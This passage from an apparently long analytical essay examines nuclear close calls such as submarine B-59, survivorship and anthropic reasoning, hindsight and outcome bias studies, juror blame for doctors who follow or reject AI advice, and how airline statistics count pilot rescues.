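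American sailors also exceeded their orders. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, recalled in 2002 that his crew resented an order to drop only practice depth charges on the submarine beneath them. They packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart near the hull. Lewis and colleagues write that there is reason to think India's army chief escalated a huge exercise in 1986–87 in the hope of provoking a war with Pakistan. They include this episode as background to the 1999 case, not as a separate entry.

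These omissions matter because the report recommends using examples from the list to develop military training in "listening to one's own intuition." The battery commander in Cuba may well have been following his intuition too. A course built on the 13 cases would teach officers about intuitions that turned out well, but not how often intuition misleads.

Other compilers have defined close calls differently. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 incidents, including the Second World War. They chose not to score how close each came to war, because experts disagree too much. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed dozens of alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that none had come very close. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow have run experiments on why experts disagree so much about such near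 misses. Andrew Bennett, in a chapter on assessing nuclear risk, writes that secrecy will keep any list biased and incomplete, and that a better list could at most help set a lower bound on the risk.

### Submarine B-59

Vasily Arkhipov's case is the one most often told alongside Petrov's. He is another Soviet officer whom popular accounts call the man who saved the world. On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that has published records of the voyage over two decades. Lewis and colleagues put the number at three.

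By 27 October American ships and aircraft had surrounded one of the four, B-59, and were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but Moscow had not told the submarines. B-59's batteries were almost flat, the temperature in most compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. Arkhipov was on board as chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade.

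The most famous version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he says that after about four hours of explosions an exhausted Savitsky summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. "We will die, but we will sink them all," Savitsky shouted. By Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger largely on his own, and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov.

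Arkhipov's only known public statement puts the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced that night. According to *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, his account to a Moscow conference in 1997, a plane flew over the conning tower at 20 to 30 metres, switched on searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge, and opened fire. Arkhipov said the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. "That is war," he said. But the light left the captain unable to give any order, and when he could see again, it was clear that the shots were passing alongside.

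Arkhipov did not say that he had prevented a nuclear launch or that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo. He had reasons to play the incident down. He was answering a newspaper article based on Orlov's story, which he regarded as part of a plot against the Soviet armed forces, and Savitsky, his former comrade, was dead. The National Security Archive reads the talk as implicit confirmation that a nuclear launch was possible. Arkhipov's hypothetical fits that reading, but an officer might also have said the same thing if the danger had only ever been hypothetical.

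Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, described the missing intervention in a 2012 interview. He said that Savitsky believed war had begun, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, and tried to go below, but the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

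Plokhy reconstructs two separate scares from these stories. In The American Scholar's summary, Arkhipov first talked Savitsky out of firing while they were submerged. After the plane's attack, Savitsky ordered a dive and meant to repeat his earlier order, but the signals officer's lamp had caught in the hatchway. The delay gave both men time to see a message from the destroyer *Cony* apologising and promising that no attack was coming.

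The most dramatic part of the B-59 story has the weakest evidence. Of the men who have described the scene on the tower, only Arkhipov was there. Orlov and Ketov were not, and neither were two other B-59 officers who later backed the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo. The report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident. Baum and colleagues note that in some accounts Arkhipov refused to permit a launch, while in others he only calmed the captain and the submarine was never close to firing.

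An order to ready a torpedo also does not prove that the captain intends to fire it. According to Lewis and colleagues, Captain Nikolai Shumkov of B-130, another of the four submarines, gave a similar order mainly for show, because he feared that the political officer would report him for seeming reluctant. Savitsky sounds more sincere in Orlov's account. But even if he meant it, a nuclear war would have required the order to reach the torpedo officer, the other senior officers to agree, the weapon to hit something, and the United States to respond with its own nuclear weapons. As with Petrov, the chance that the intervention averted a nuclear war is the product of the probabilities of several uncertain steps.

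If Ketov is right, the signalling equipment that blocked the stairway also helped prevent the launch. Suppose Savitsky would have gone below and fired if either Arkhipov or the obstruction had been absent. Then both were necessary to prevent the launch, and crediting one does not reduce the credit due to the other. Showing that luck was necessary therefore does not show that judgement was unimportant. In Plokhy's version, the apology from the *Cony* may have been enough to calm Savitsky, in which case Arkhipov played a smaller part in the second scare.

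Whichever version is true, no machine on B-59 gave a false warning or a bad recommendation. The danger came from an exhausted man's reading of events, which one other man, possibly two, may have corrected. The case supports requiring more than one person's consent before a launch. It is much weaker evidence that people should be able to overrule machines, because it was the human in charge whose judgement nearly failed.

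The submarine commanders kept the story quiet for almost 40 years, which also complicates the usual expectation that rescues get recorded. Stopping a colleague embarrasses him, rather than the builders of a faulty satellite, and his friends may protect him even after his death. Rescues of this kind could be more common than the record suggests.

### Luck and the survivors' record

Lewis and colleagues write that the world has been lucky. Benoît Pelopidas, one of the report's four authors, has since developed this into a criticism of his whole field. His *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he defines nuclear luck and accuses scholars of a "survivability bias". Roughly, his worry is that everyone who studies these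 crises lives in a world where they ended well, and so can easily mistake good luck for good control. The lamp in the hatchway is an example of the kind of luck he means, since no safety procedure put it there.

A more radical argument holds that survivors cannot learn the true risk from their own history. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2010 for disasters that could end human life, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. People can never find a disaster that killed everyone in their own past, because they would not exist if one had happened. The three called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes people underestimate the danger. For events certain to kill everyone, they wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

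Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, sets out their reasoning with a simple model. Before each generation there is a chance p that a supervolcano erupts, and life survives any eruption with chance q. A generation then has three possible beginnings: no eruption (chance 1 − p), an eruption that life survives (pq) and an eruption that ends everything. Survivors can have only the first two in their past, so the share of past generations in which they should expect to find an eruption is

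pq / (1 − p + pq).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, survivors would see eruptions at a rate of 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The true rate is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher. It seems to follow that people who find eruptions in 1 generation out of 11 should multiply that rate by 5.5 to estimate the true one.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation derives what survivors will see from a known p, but real survivors have to estimate p from what they have seen. Their long survival is also evidence against the high rate, because it would be extremely unlikely if eruptions were as common and deadly as the example supposes.

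A small example shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose life has survived 11 generations with one eruption. The probability of that history is 11 × p × q × (1 − p)¹⁰. With q at 0.1, this is about 0.039 if p is 1 in 11 and about 0.0005 if p is one half. The observed rate therefore makes this history about 72 times more probable than the "corrected" rate does, and the ratio grows with a longer history. The value of q doesn't affect the ratio because it multiplies both probabilities.

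Thomas argues that the survivors can still learn about p from their survival, even though they could not have seen anything else. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no such eruptions. Only Jill could have lived to see an eruption wipe out life on Earth, but both know the same history, and Thomas argues that they should draw the same conclusion from it. Since Jill can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that it is fairly safe, Jack can too.

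Thomas uses an example to distinguish this from ordinary survivorship bias. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that none has died of a heart attack, because he would have found ten living centenarians whatever the diet did. A researcher who picked ten people at random when they were young, and saw all of them reach 100, would have impressive evidence. Thomas thinks Jack is closer to the second researcher. He acknowledges that the full argument depends on a disputed question in anthropics about how to assign probabilities when the number of people who ever live depends on the event in question. His answer, to match one's beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, seems sensible, but other philosophers reject it.

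### What surviving 13 close calls shows

Thomas's model treats q as known and estimates how often eruptions happen. For nuclear close calls, we have at least a rough count but don't know how dangerous each one was. The same logic applies, with q as the chance that a close call passes without nuclear war. If close calls are independent and q is the same for each, the chance of surviving k of them is q^k.

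Three of the 13 cases belong to the Cuban missile crisis, and a fourth, the Penkovsky warning, came weeks later, so the four are hardly independent. The last column of the table counts them as one close call, which reduces the total to ten.

| q | Chance of surviving 13 | Chance of surviving 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
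| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Surviving all 13 close calls is about 4,200 times more likely if each carried a 5% risk of war than if each carried a 50% risk. Someone who thought both values equally plausible beforehand should therefore almost rule out 50%. Survival is evidence that the risk in these cases was, on the whole, much lower than that.

The world's survival of all 13 close calls is not evidence that they were safe. If each had carried a 5% risk of war, the chance of surviving them all would have been only about even, and a 10% risk also fits the record reasonably well. Someone who initially considered every probability of war per close call from 0 to 1 equally likely would, after 13 survivals, put the chance that the next one ends in war at 1 in 15. These numbers are compatible with both Tertrais's view that none of the incidents came close to war and the view of Lewis and colleagues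 that the world has been lucky.

We can also infer little about any one case from the calculation. Stigler (2016) recounts in *The Danger of False Peril* that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the missile crisis at "between one in three and even". If every case on the list had been that dangerous, the chance of surviving them all would be between 1 in 8,192 and about 1 in 195. But if the missile crisis, which accounts for three cases, carried a 50% risk of war overall and each of the ten other cases carried a 1% risk, the chance would be 45%, not much lower than the 51% for 13 cases at 5% each. The peaceful end of the other cases therefore would not count against Kennedy's estimate for the missile crisis.

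A longer list does not by itself make the past look more dangerous. Baum and colleagues' collection contains 59 incidents besides the world war. For those 59 to have the same 51% chance of passing peacefully, q would have to be about 0.989, a risk of roughly 1% each. Survival limits the total risk across all the incidents, so a longer list means a lower average risk per incident. If a compiler adds dozens of minor alarms and still describes each as a brush with catastrophe, the absence of war contradicts that description.

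The value of q has probably also changed over time. NORAD revised its standards of evidence after the 1979 alarm, and India and Pakistan had acquired nuclear arsenals by 2002. An average over 1962 to 2002 is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a crisis between different states with different weapons.

The anthropic shadow is a smaller problem for nuclear war than for supervolcanoes. Lewis and colleagues cite estimates that even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Most of humanity might still survive such a war, and the survivors would have records of it. If nuclear wars had been likely and people usually survived them, most observers today would be looking back on one. The absence of such a war is therefore evidence about how likely nuclear war was, even if Thomas is wrong about events that kill everyone.

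None of this shows how much human judgement contributed. The chance q includes the effects of whatever Arkhipov, Petrov and the others did, along with those of the spare radars, the rules on consent and the jammed lamp. A high q could mean that individuals kept rescuing a dangerous system or that the system was fairly safe without them. Separating the two would require knowing the chance of surviving the same episodes with different people, or a machine, in the same positions. As Lewis and colleagues describe the 13 cases, a machine could not have launched a weapon without a human decision in any of them, so the list does not show what a fully automatic system would have done.

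## Experiments on judging near misses after the fact

One case can almost never prove an estimate of a past danger wrong. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, made this point about the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Someone might put that chance at zero, 7% or 98.6%, and the peaceful outcome would refute only an estimate of 100%. Psychologists can still find out what influences such estimates by giving different people the same case with different endings. Any systematic difference in their judgments must then come from the ending.

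### How a known ending changes the odds

In Fischhoff's first experiment, about 370 students in Israel read short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. Others also read one of four endings, presented as the true one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

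Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. False endings had the same effect. The estimated chance of a stalemate without a settlement rose from 32% to 48% among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students who had read an ending rated it more likely. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

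The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7 if they thought the British had won and at 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. An accident inquiry could easily read a control-room log the same way, and treat an entry as an obvious warning even though it looked like any other at the time.

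Fischhoff's other two experiments rule out the defence that students reasonably gave higher estimates because learning that the British won had taught them something about wars of that kind. In the second, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as they would have without it, and they still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't known it. In the third, 94 students had to guess other students' answers, and those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points too high for it. The third task resembles that of a reviewer deciding what an operator could have foreseen.

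FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the second experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues ran the successful one in 2021, with 890 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.60. (Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The same team also repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 participants and found d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

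One of the failures is *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), which tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who didn't. Pooling all the comparisons gave d = 0.12, but the reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided and may contain an error. The other failure, Pinto (2024), also looked at symptoms of depression and reports its main result in almost the same words. The two papers may describe the same data, in which case there is one success and one failure.

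People may also be better at ignoring a known outcome than Fischhoff's students were. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew how an event had ended gave that ending a 59% chance. When asked to judge it in foresight, they lowered the figure to 49%, a correction about as large as the usual bias. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew it, yet remembered their own expectations as closer to it than they had been. So a reviewer can honestly call an accident unforeseeable and still remember expecting it more than they did.

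Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size depends a good deal on the question. An average shift of 10 points is small compared with how much specialists disagree about Petrov's alarm.

### The same decision with two results

The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain that keeps him from work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although they had the same information about the odds as the doctor.

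Across all the matched cases, good results raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the decisions that turned out well higher than those that did not.

The sample of twenty students was very small, and each student saw the same decision with both endings, so some repeated their earlier rating. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the bypass case online with 692 adults, each of whom read only one version.

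| Who decided to operate | Rating if the operation succeeded | Rating if the patient died | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large effects. The table also shows that participants judged the doctor and the patient alike after a success, but judged the doctor more harshly than the patient after a death. If this holds in other fields, a professional who overrides a machine and gets a bad outcome will be judged more harshly than an amateur who does the same.

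Most of the adults in the 2023 experiment did not share the students' view that results are irrelevant. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether the outcome should count, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher when it succeeded (d = 0.64). Many reviewers of real overrides may therefore need to be persuaded that the result is a poor guide to the decision before they can learn to disregard it. No group read the case without an ending, so the experiment cannot show whether success raises the rating, death lowers it, or both.

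Reviewers can legitimately use results to judge a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer often doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is some evidence that the decision-maker ignored a warning. Their experiments ruled out this inference by stating the probabilities. Baron and Hershey add that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. That may be a sensible use of investigators' time, but it means that a careless override is rarely reviewed if it turns out well by luck.

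One of their later experiments bears directly on overrides because it included the outcome of the option not chosen. Forty students rated people who chose between certain sums of money and gambles, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case a man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he learns how the gamble came out whether he takes it or not.

| The man's choice | Gamble wins | Gamble loses |
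|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Takes the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

The students thought more highly of the man who took the $200 if the gamble would have lost. Across all the cases, the result of the chosen option moved the ratings by 9.9 points and the result of the option not chosen moved them by 5.0. Revealing what would have happened supplies the missing loss needed to calculate the benefit of an override. It does not remove outcome bias, because reviewers can then credit or blame the person for a second result that depended on luck.

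### Near misses that pass for successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped avert failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed. The NASA participants evidently showed this pattern too.

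In their second set of studies, participants who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than those who did not. The participants who knew felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This is a problem for safety managers who try to correct complacency with statistics, because people can accept the stated probability and still feel less afraid.

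Whether a near miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. The pattern held among people with differing levels of real experience with the hazards.

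In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the two interpretations "resilient" and "vulnerable". If a chance pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide, for example, the owner may conclude that the house is in a safe spot (resilient) or that only a few trees kept the mud out (vulnerable). Dillon thinks the interpretation changes how bad the consequences seem more than how likely the event seems.

She also describes a field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter with a less worrying result. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found that this needless evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave for Hurricane Fran later that year. Effects that are clear in a written scenario may matter much less when a real storm is approaching and people can consult forecasts and neighbours.

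A successful override supports two interpretations. Suppose an automatic controller in a chemical plant is about to open the wrong valve and an operator stops it. The plant's manager can truthfully report both that the safeguard worked and that the controller nearly caused an accident.

What the incident implies about future risk depends on two quantities. Let f be the chance on any day that the controller makes a dangerous error, and c the chance that the operator catches it. The daily chance of an accident is then

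f × (1 − c).

One rescue is evidence that both f and c are higher than people thought. Suppose the engineers had estimated f at 1 in 1,000 and considered every value of c from 0 to 1 equally likely. Their average estimate of c was one half, so they estimated the risk at 1 in 2,000. After a single catch, their average estimate of c rises to two thirds. If they also double their estimate of f to 1 in 500, the estimated risk rises to 1/500 × 1/3, or 1 in 1,500. If the controller has such a long record that one error raises their estimate of f by only a fifth, the estimated risk falls to 1 in 2,500.

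The same rescue can thus be bad news about a new machine and good news about an old one. A manager who describes it only as proof that the safeguard works has raised their estimate of c but ignored f. A manager who describes it only as a near disaster has raised their estimate of f but ignored c, and may remove a useful machine or add a redundant check.

An organisation has to notice a near miss before anyone can describe it in either way. Peter Madsen, a professor of business who has studied NASA since the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, found that people there recognised more near misses when leaders stressed the importance of a project and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. He says in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* that people find it hard to see an event without "an overtly bad outcome" as a near miss. Reported near misses may therefore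 rise because the managers have changed, even if the equipment is no more dangerous than before.

### Experts and the histories they reject

Students who read a paragraph about Nepal know little else about the subject, so specialists might do better. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), by Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow, reports a series of studies that tested professional observers of world politics on close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history very nearly took another course.

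Experts with strong general theories tended to reject claims of close calls that threatened those theories. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence is robust, for instance, has a reason to doubt that a small accident could have turned a Cold War crisis into a war. Experts who disliked leaving questions open resisted such claims most strongly.

Some of this resistance is reasonable. Experts should assign a lower probability to events that a well-supported theory makes unlikely. But an expert can easily reason in a circle, using the theory to dismiss a close call and then counting the peaceful ending as further support for the theory. Someone who thinks that complex systems are always on the edge of failure will make the same mistake in the other direction, treating every false alarm as a near disaster and the growing list as confirmation.

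Tetlock and Lebow also found an opposite effect. They asked experts how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been to end more violently than it did. Experts gave higher estimates when they first broke the violent endings down into more specific ones, such as wars that stayed local or spread, even though listing the forms a war might take does not change its probability. As a result, their estimates for peace and violence could add up to more than 100%. Experts who were more willing to consider alternative histories were also more prone to this error.

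In an invented example, an expert puts the overall chance that a crisis would have ended violently at 10%. The interviewer then asks about four separate ways that could have happened, and the expert gives them 6%, 5%, 4% and 3%. Each figure is small, but they add up to 18%. The total is higher because each scenario has become easier to imagine, not because the expert has learned anything new about the crisis.

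Together, the two effects make an expert's verdict on a famous rescue hard to use, because it depends on the theory the expert already held and on how much detail the interviewer asked for. Detailed scenarios do not reliably correct a dogmatic expert's estimate, since they can push it past the right value as easily as towards it, and nobody knows what that value is. Agreement among experts doesn't help much if they all trained in the same theory.

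The way a calculation is set up can have a similar influence. If an analyst divides one route to war into successive steps, as in the estimate for Petrov's alarm, each added step lowers the result because the analyst is multiplying fractions. If the analyst instead lists many separate routes and adds their probabilities, each added route raises it. Two analysts could therefore agree on the facts and still reach very different results, unless each adjusts the individual estimates for how the problem was divided.

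### Blame for rejecting and for following a machine

Participants in these experiments faced no consequences for the ratings and probabilities they gave, but a court's verdict can end a professional's career. The verdict will often depend on whether jurors think the professional should have followed the automated system's advice.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had a representative sample of 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a case in which a doctor's treatment harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

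When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. This may be because jurors give credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI. A doctor who rejects standard advice gets neither credit, while one who receives non-standard advice gets one or the other, and the two seem to count about equally. Doctors who worry about lawsuits are therefore safer accepting standard advice, but they face about the same legal risk whether they accept or reject non-standard advice.

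In that study, following the AI always changed which treatment the patient received. Michael Bernstein and colleagues instead held the doctor's mistake constant in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. Depending on the version, the radiologist had no AI, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed.

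| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| Also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| Flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The last row describes a harmful override and the row above it a missed override. In both, the radiologist made the same error and the patient suffered the same harm, but the harmful override drew more blame, by 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 for the cancer. Agreeing with a mistaken AI reduced blame little or not at all compared with having no AI. Most of the difference therefore comes from extra blame for rejecting a correct warning.

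Part of the penalty is fair, since a radiologist who has seen a flag has more reason to look again. How much more depends on how often the flags are wrong. If an AI catches 90% of brain bleeds and flags 10% of healthy scans, then in 1,000 scans with 10 bleeds, it will flag 9 of the bleeds and 99 healthy scans. A radiologist would be right to reject 11 of every 12 flags, but the jury hears only about the one that was correct. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling participants how often the AI's flags were wrong reduced the blame in the brain-bleed case.

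Neither study tested the opposite error in radiology, where a doctor follows a false flag and the patient has a needless operation. The studies also did not include an override that spared the patient harm, because such a patient would have no grounds to sue. The experiments therefore compare the penalties for two kinds of failure and leave out any credit a doctor might get for preventing harm.

Mock jurors also have a much easier task than real ones. They read a short summary that states the error as a fact, and they answer alone within minutes. A real jury hears expert witnesses for both sides, receives instructions from a judge and has to reach a verdict together. An accident investigator may spend months working out what was on the operator's screen. That work could reduce the effect of knowing the outcome, or it could supply more details to fit into an explanation of it. The experiments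 show that the outcome can change a verdict when all else is equal, but not how much to correct for this in a real inquiry, where a bad outcome may also be evidence about the decision.

People who expect to be blamed for overriding a system may override it less often. A radiologist who believes a jury would punish her for rejecting an AI's flag may order another scan that she considers pointless. The hospital's records will then show that she followed the AI, and anyone who counts her overrides will underestimate how often she thought it was wrong.

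## Airline pilots, whose failures are recorded better than their rescues

Investigators may spend years reconstructing what a crew did before a crash, but when a crew notices a faulty instrument, switches to a spare and lands on time, the only record may be a line in the maintenance log. A few rescues become famous, such as the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, but in everyday airline flying a harmful act is far more likely to be recorded than a helpful one, as in the earlier invented example with the recording chances swapped. Most of the available figures cover all crew responses to faulty equipment, not just overrides of automated systems.

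### What the human-error share measures

Jon Holbrook's 2019 NASA presentation, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, quotes the usual estimate that human error contributes to 70% to 80% of aviation accidents. SmartCockpit's *The Role Of Human Factors In Improving Safety* puts the figure at more than 70% for accidents in which airliners are damaged beyond repair.

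Such figures come from accident reports. Investigators list the factors that contributed to an accident, and analysts later sort them into categories. PARC/CAST (2013), a study of flight path management by a joint working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry, did this for 26 accidents. More than 60% involved an error in flying by hand. In more than half, the pilots had lost track of what the automated systems were doing, and in about a quarter they had trusted those systems too much. The categories overlap, so one accident can count under several human errors and a mechanical fault. The hand-flying errors include failed attempts to recover from an upset, so a crew that tries to save a faulty aircraft and fails can add to the human-error share.

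The share is also sensitive to how investigators attribute a single accident. Broderick, in *Aviation Safety's Toughest Challenge*, reports eight fatal airline accidents worldwide in 2025. Attributing one of them differently would move that year's share by 12.5 percentage points.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) describes how the share of accidents attributed to pilot error is used to argue for removing pilots. In its 2016 plan for air taxis, Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible".

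That conclusion needs a number that accident statistics don't contain. Suppose that airlines have 100 accidents and human error plays a part in 80. Crews also prevent S other accidents, and a fully automatic aircraft would prevent a fraction m of those. Even if automation eliminated all 80 human-error accidents and introduced no errors of its own, the total would be

20 + (1 − m) × S.

Automation therefore reduces accidents only if (1 − m) × S is below 80. If S is 50, this holds for any m. If S is 10,000, the automatic aircraft must match more than 99.2% of human crews' rescues. The human-error share is 80% in both cases because its calculation doesn't include S.

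The share of accidents caused by human error can rise even if pilots get no worse. If human error causes 80 of 100 accidents and better engineering halves the other 20, its share rises from 80% to 89% (80 of 90).

### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

Estimating S requires observing flights on which nothing goes wrong. The working group had data from 9,155 such flights worldwide, collected through Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which trained observers sit in the cockpit and note problems and errors whatever the outcome.

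| Source | Cases | Share with an equipment malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flights | 9,155 | 20% |
| Major incidents | 20 | over 50% |
| Accidents | 26 | 15% |

Malfunctions were no more common in the accidents than on normal flights. Either crews handle them very well or most of them are harmless. The 20% figure doesn't show which, because PARC/CAST define a malfunction as any equipment that fails to work or works improperly, which would include minor faults. The rows are also not quite comparable, because observers noted every malfunction they considered a threat, whereas accident boards listed only those they thought had contributed. The major incidents were cases in which the pilots had coped, so their high figure shows that malfunctions can be dangerous but not how often crews fail to deal with them.

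The observers also wrote accounts of flights on which the crew managed the automation outstandingly well. Of the accounts that covered descent and landing, 59% described a bad consequence that the crew had avoided. In most of those cases, the consequence was a departure from the intended path or speed, which is much less serious than a crash.

Audits also reveal errors that happen to end well. Airlines generally expect a crew to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at a steady speed and descent rate by a certain height. According to the working group, crews abandoned only 3% of such unstable approaches. They landed safely from the other 97%, though in about a tenth of all cases they exceeded some limit, such as by touching down slightly long. The official record therefore omits bad decisions as well as good ones, and adding only the missing rescues would overstate how well pilots perform.

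LOSA covers only airlines that asked for an audit, and crews may fly more carefully with an observer behind them. Voluntary reports from pilots are even less representative, and some airlines refused to share them with the working group after lawyers used such reports in a civil suit.

### How 20% of flights became 49 million rescues

Holbrook combined the LOSA figure with ten years of airline statistics. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. He attributed 80% of the accidents, or 310, to human error and assumed that crews had intervened on 20% of the accident-free flights.

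| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Dividing 48.8 million interventions by 310 accidents involving human error gives about 157,000 interventions per accident. In 2019 Holbrook called this "a thought experiment". Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, use the same table to argue that people are a source of safety as well as error. By 2024, Holbrook was presenting the ratio as a finding that "analysis" suggests, in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*. In an opinion piece, *Embry-Riddle President Puts Forward New Approach to Resilient Performance in Aviation Safety*, Butler writes that pilots kept flights safe from malfunctions nearly 49 million times. Butler gives the number of flights as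 266 million, but 20% of that is about 53 million, not 49 million.

The table defines intervention as an error in the accident column and as dealing with a malfunction in the other. The accident rate is 6.4 per million flights with an intervention and 0.4 per million without one. Inferring from these rates that human intervention makes an accident 16 times more likely, the opposite of Holbrook's conclusion, would be no more valid than counting 49 million rescues.

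A better estimate needs r, the chance that a malfunction would have caused an accident if the crew had not dealt with it.

| r | Accidents prevented | For each accident involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

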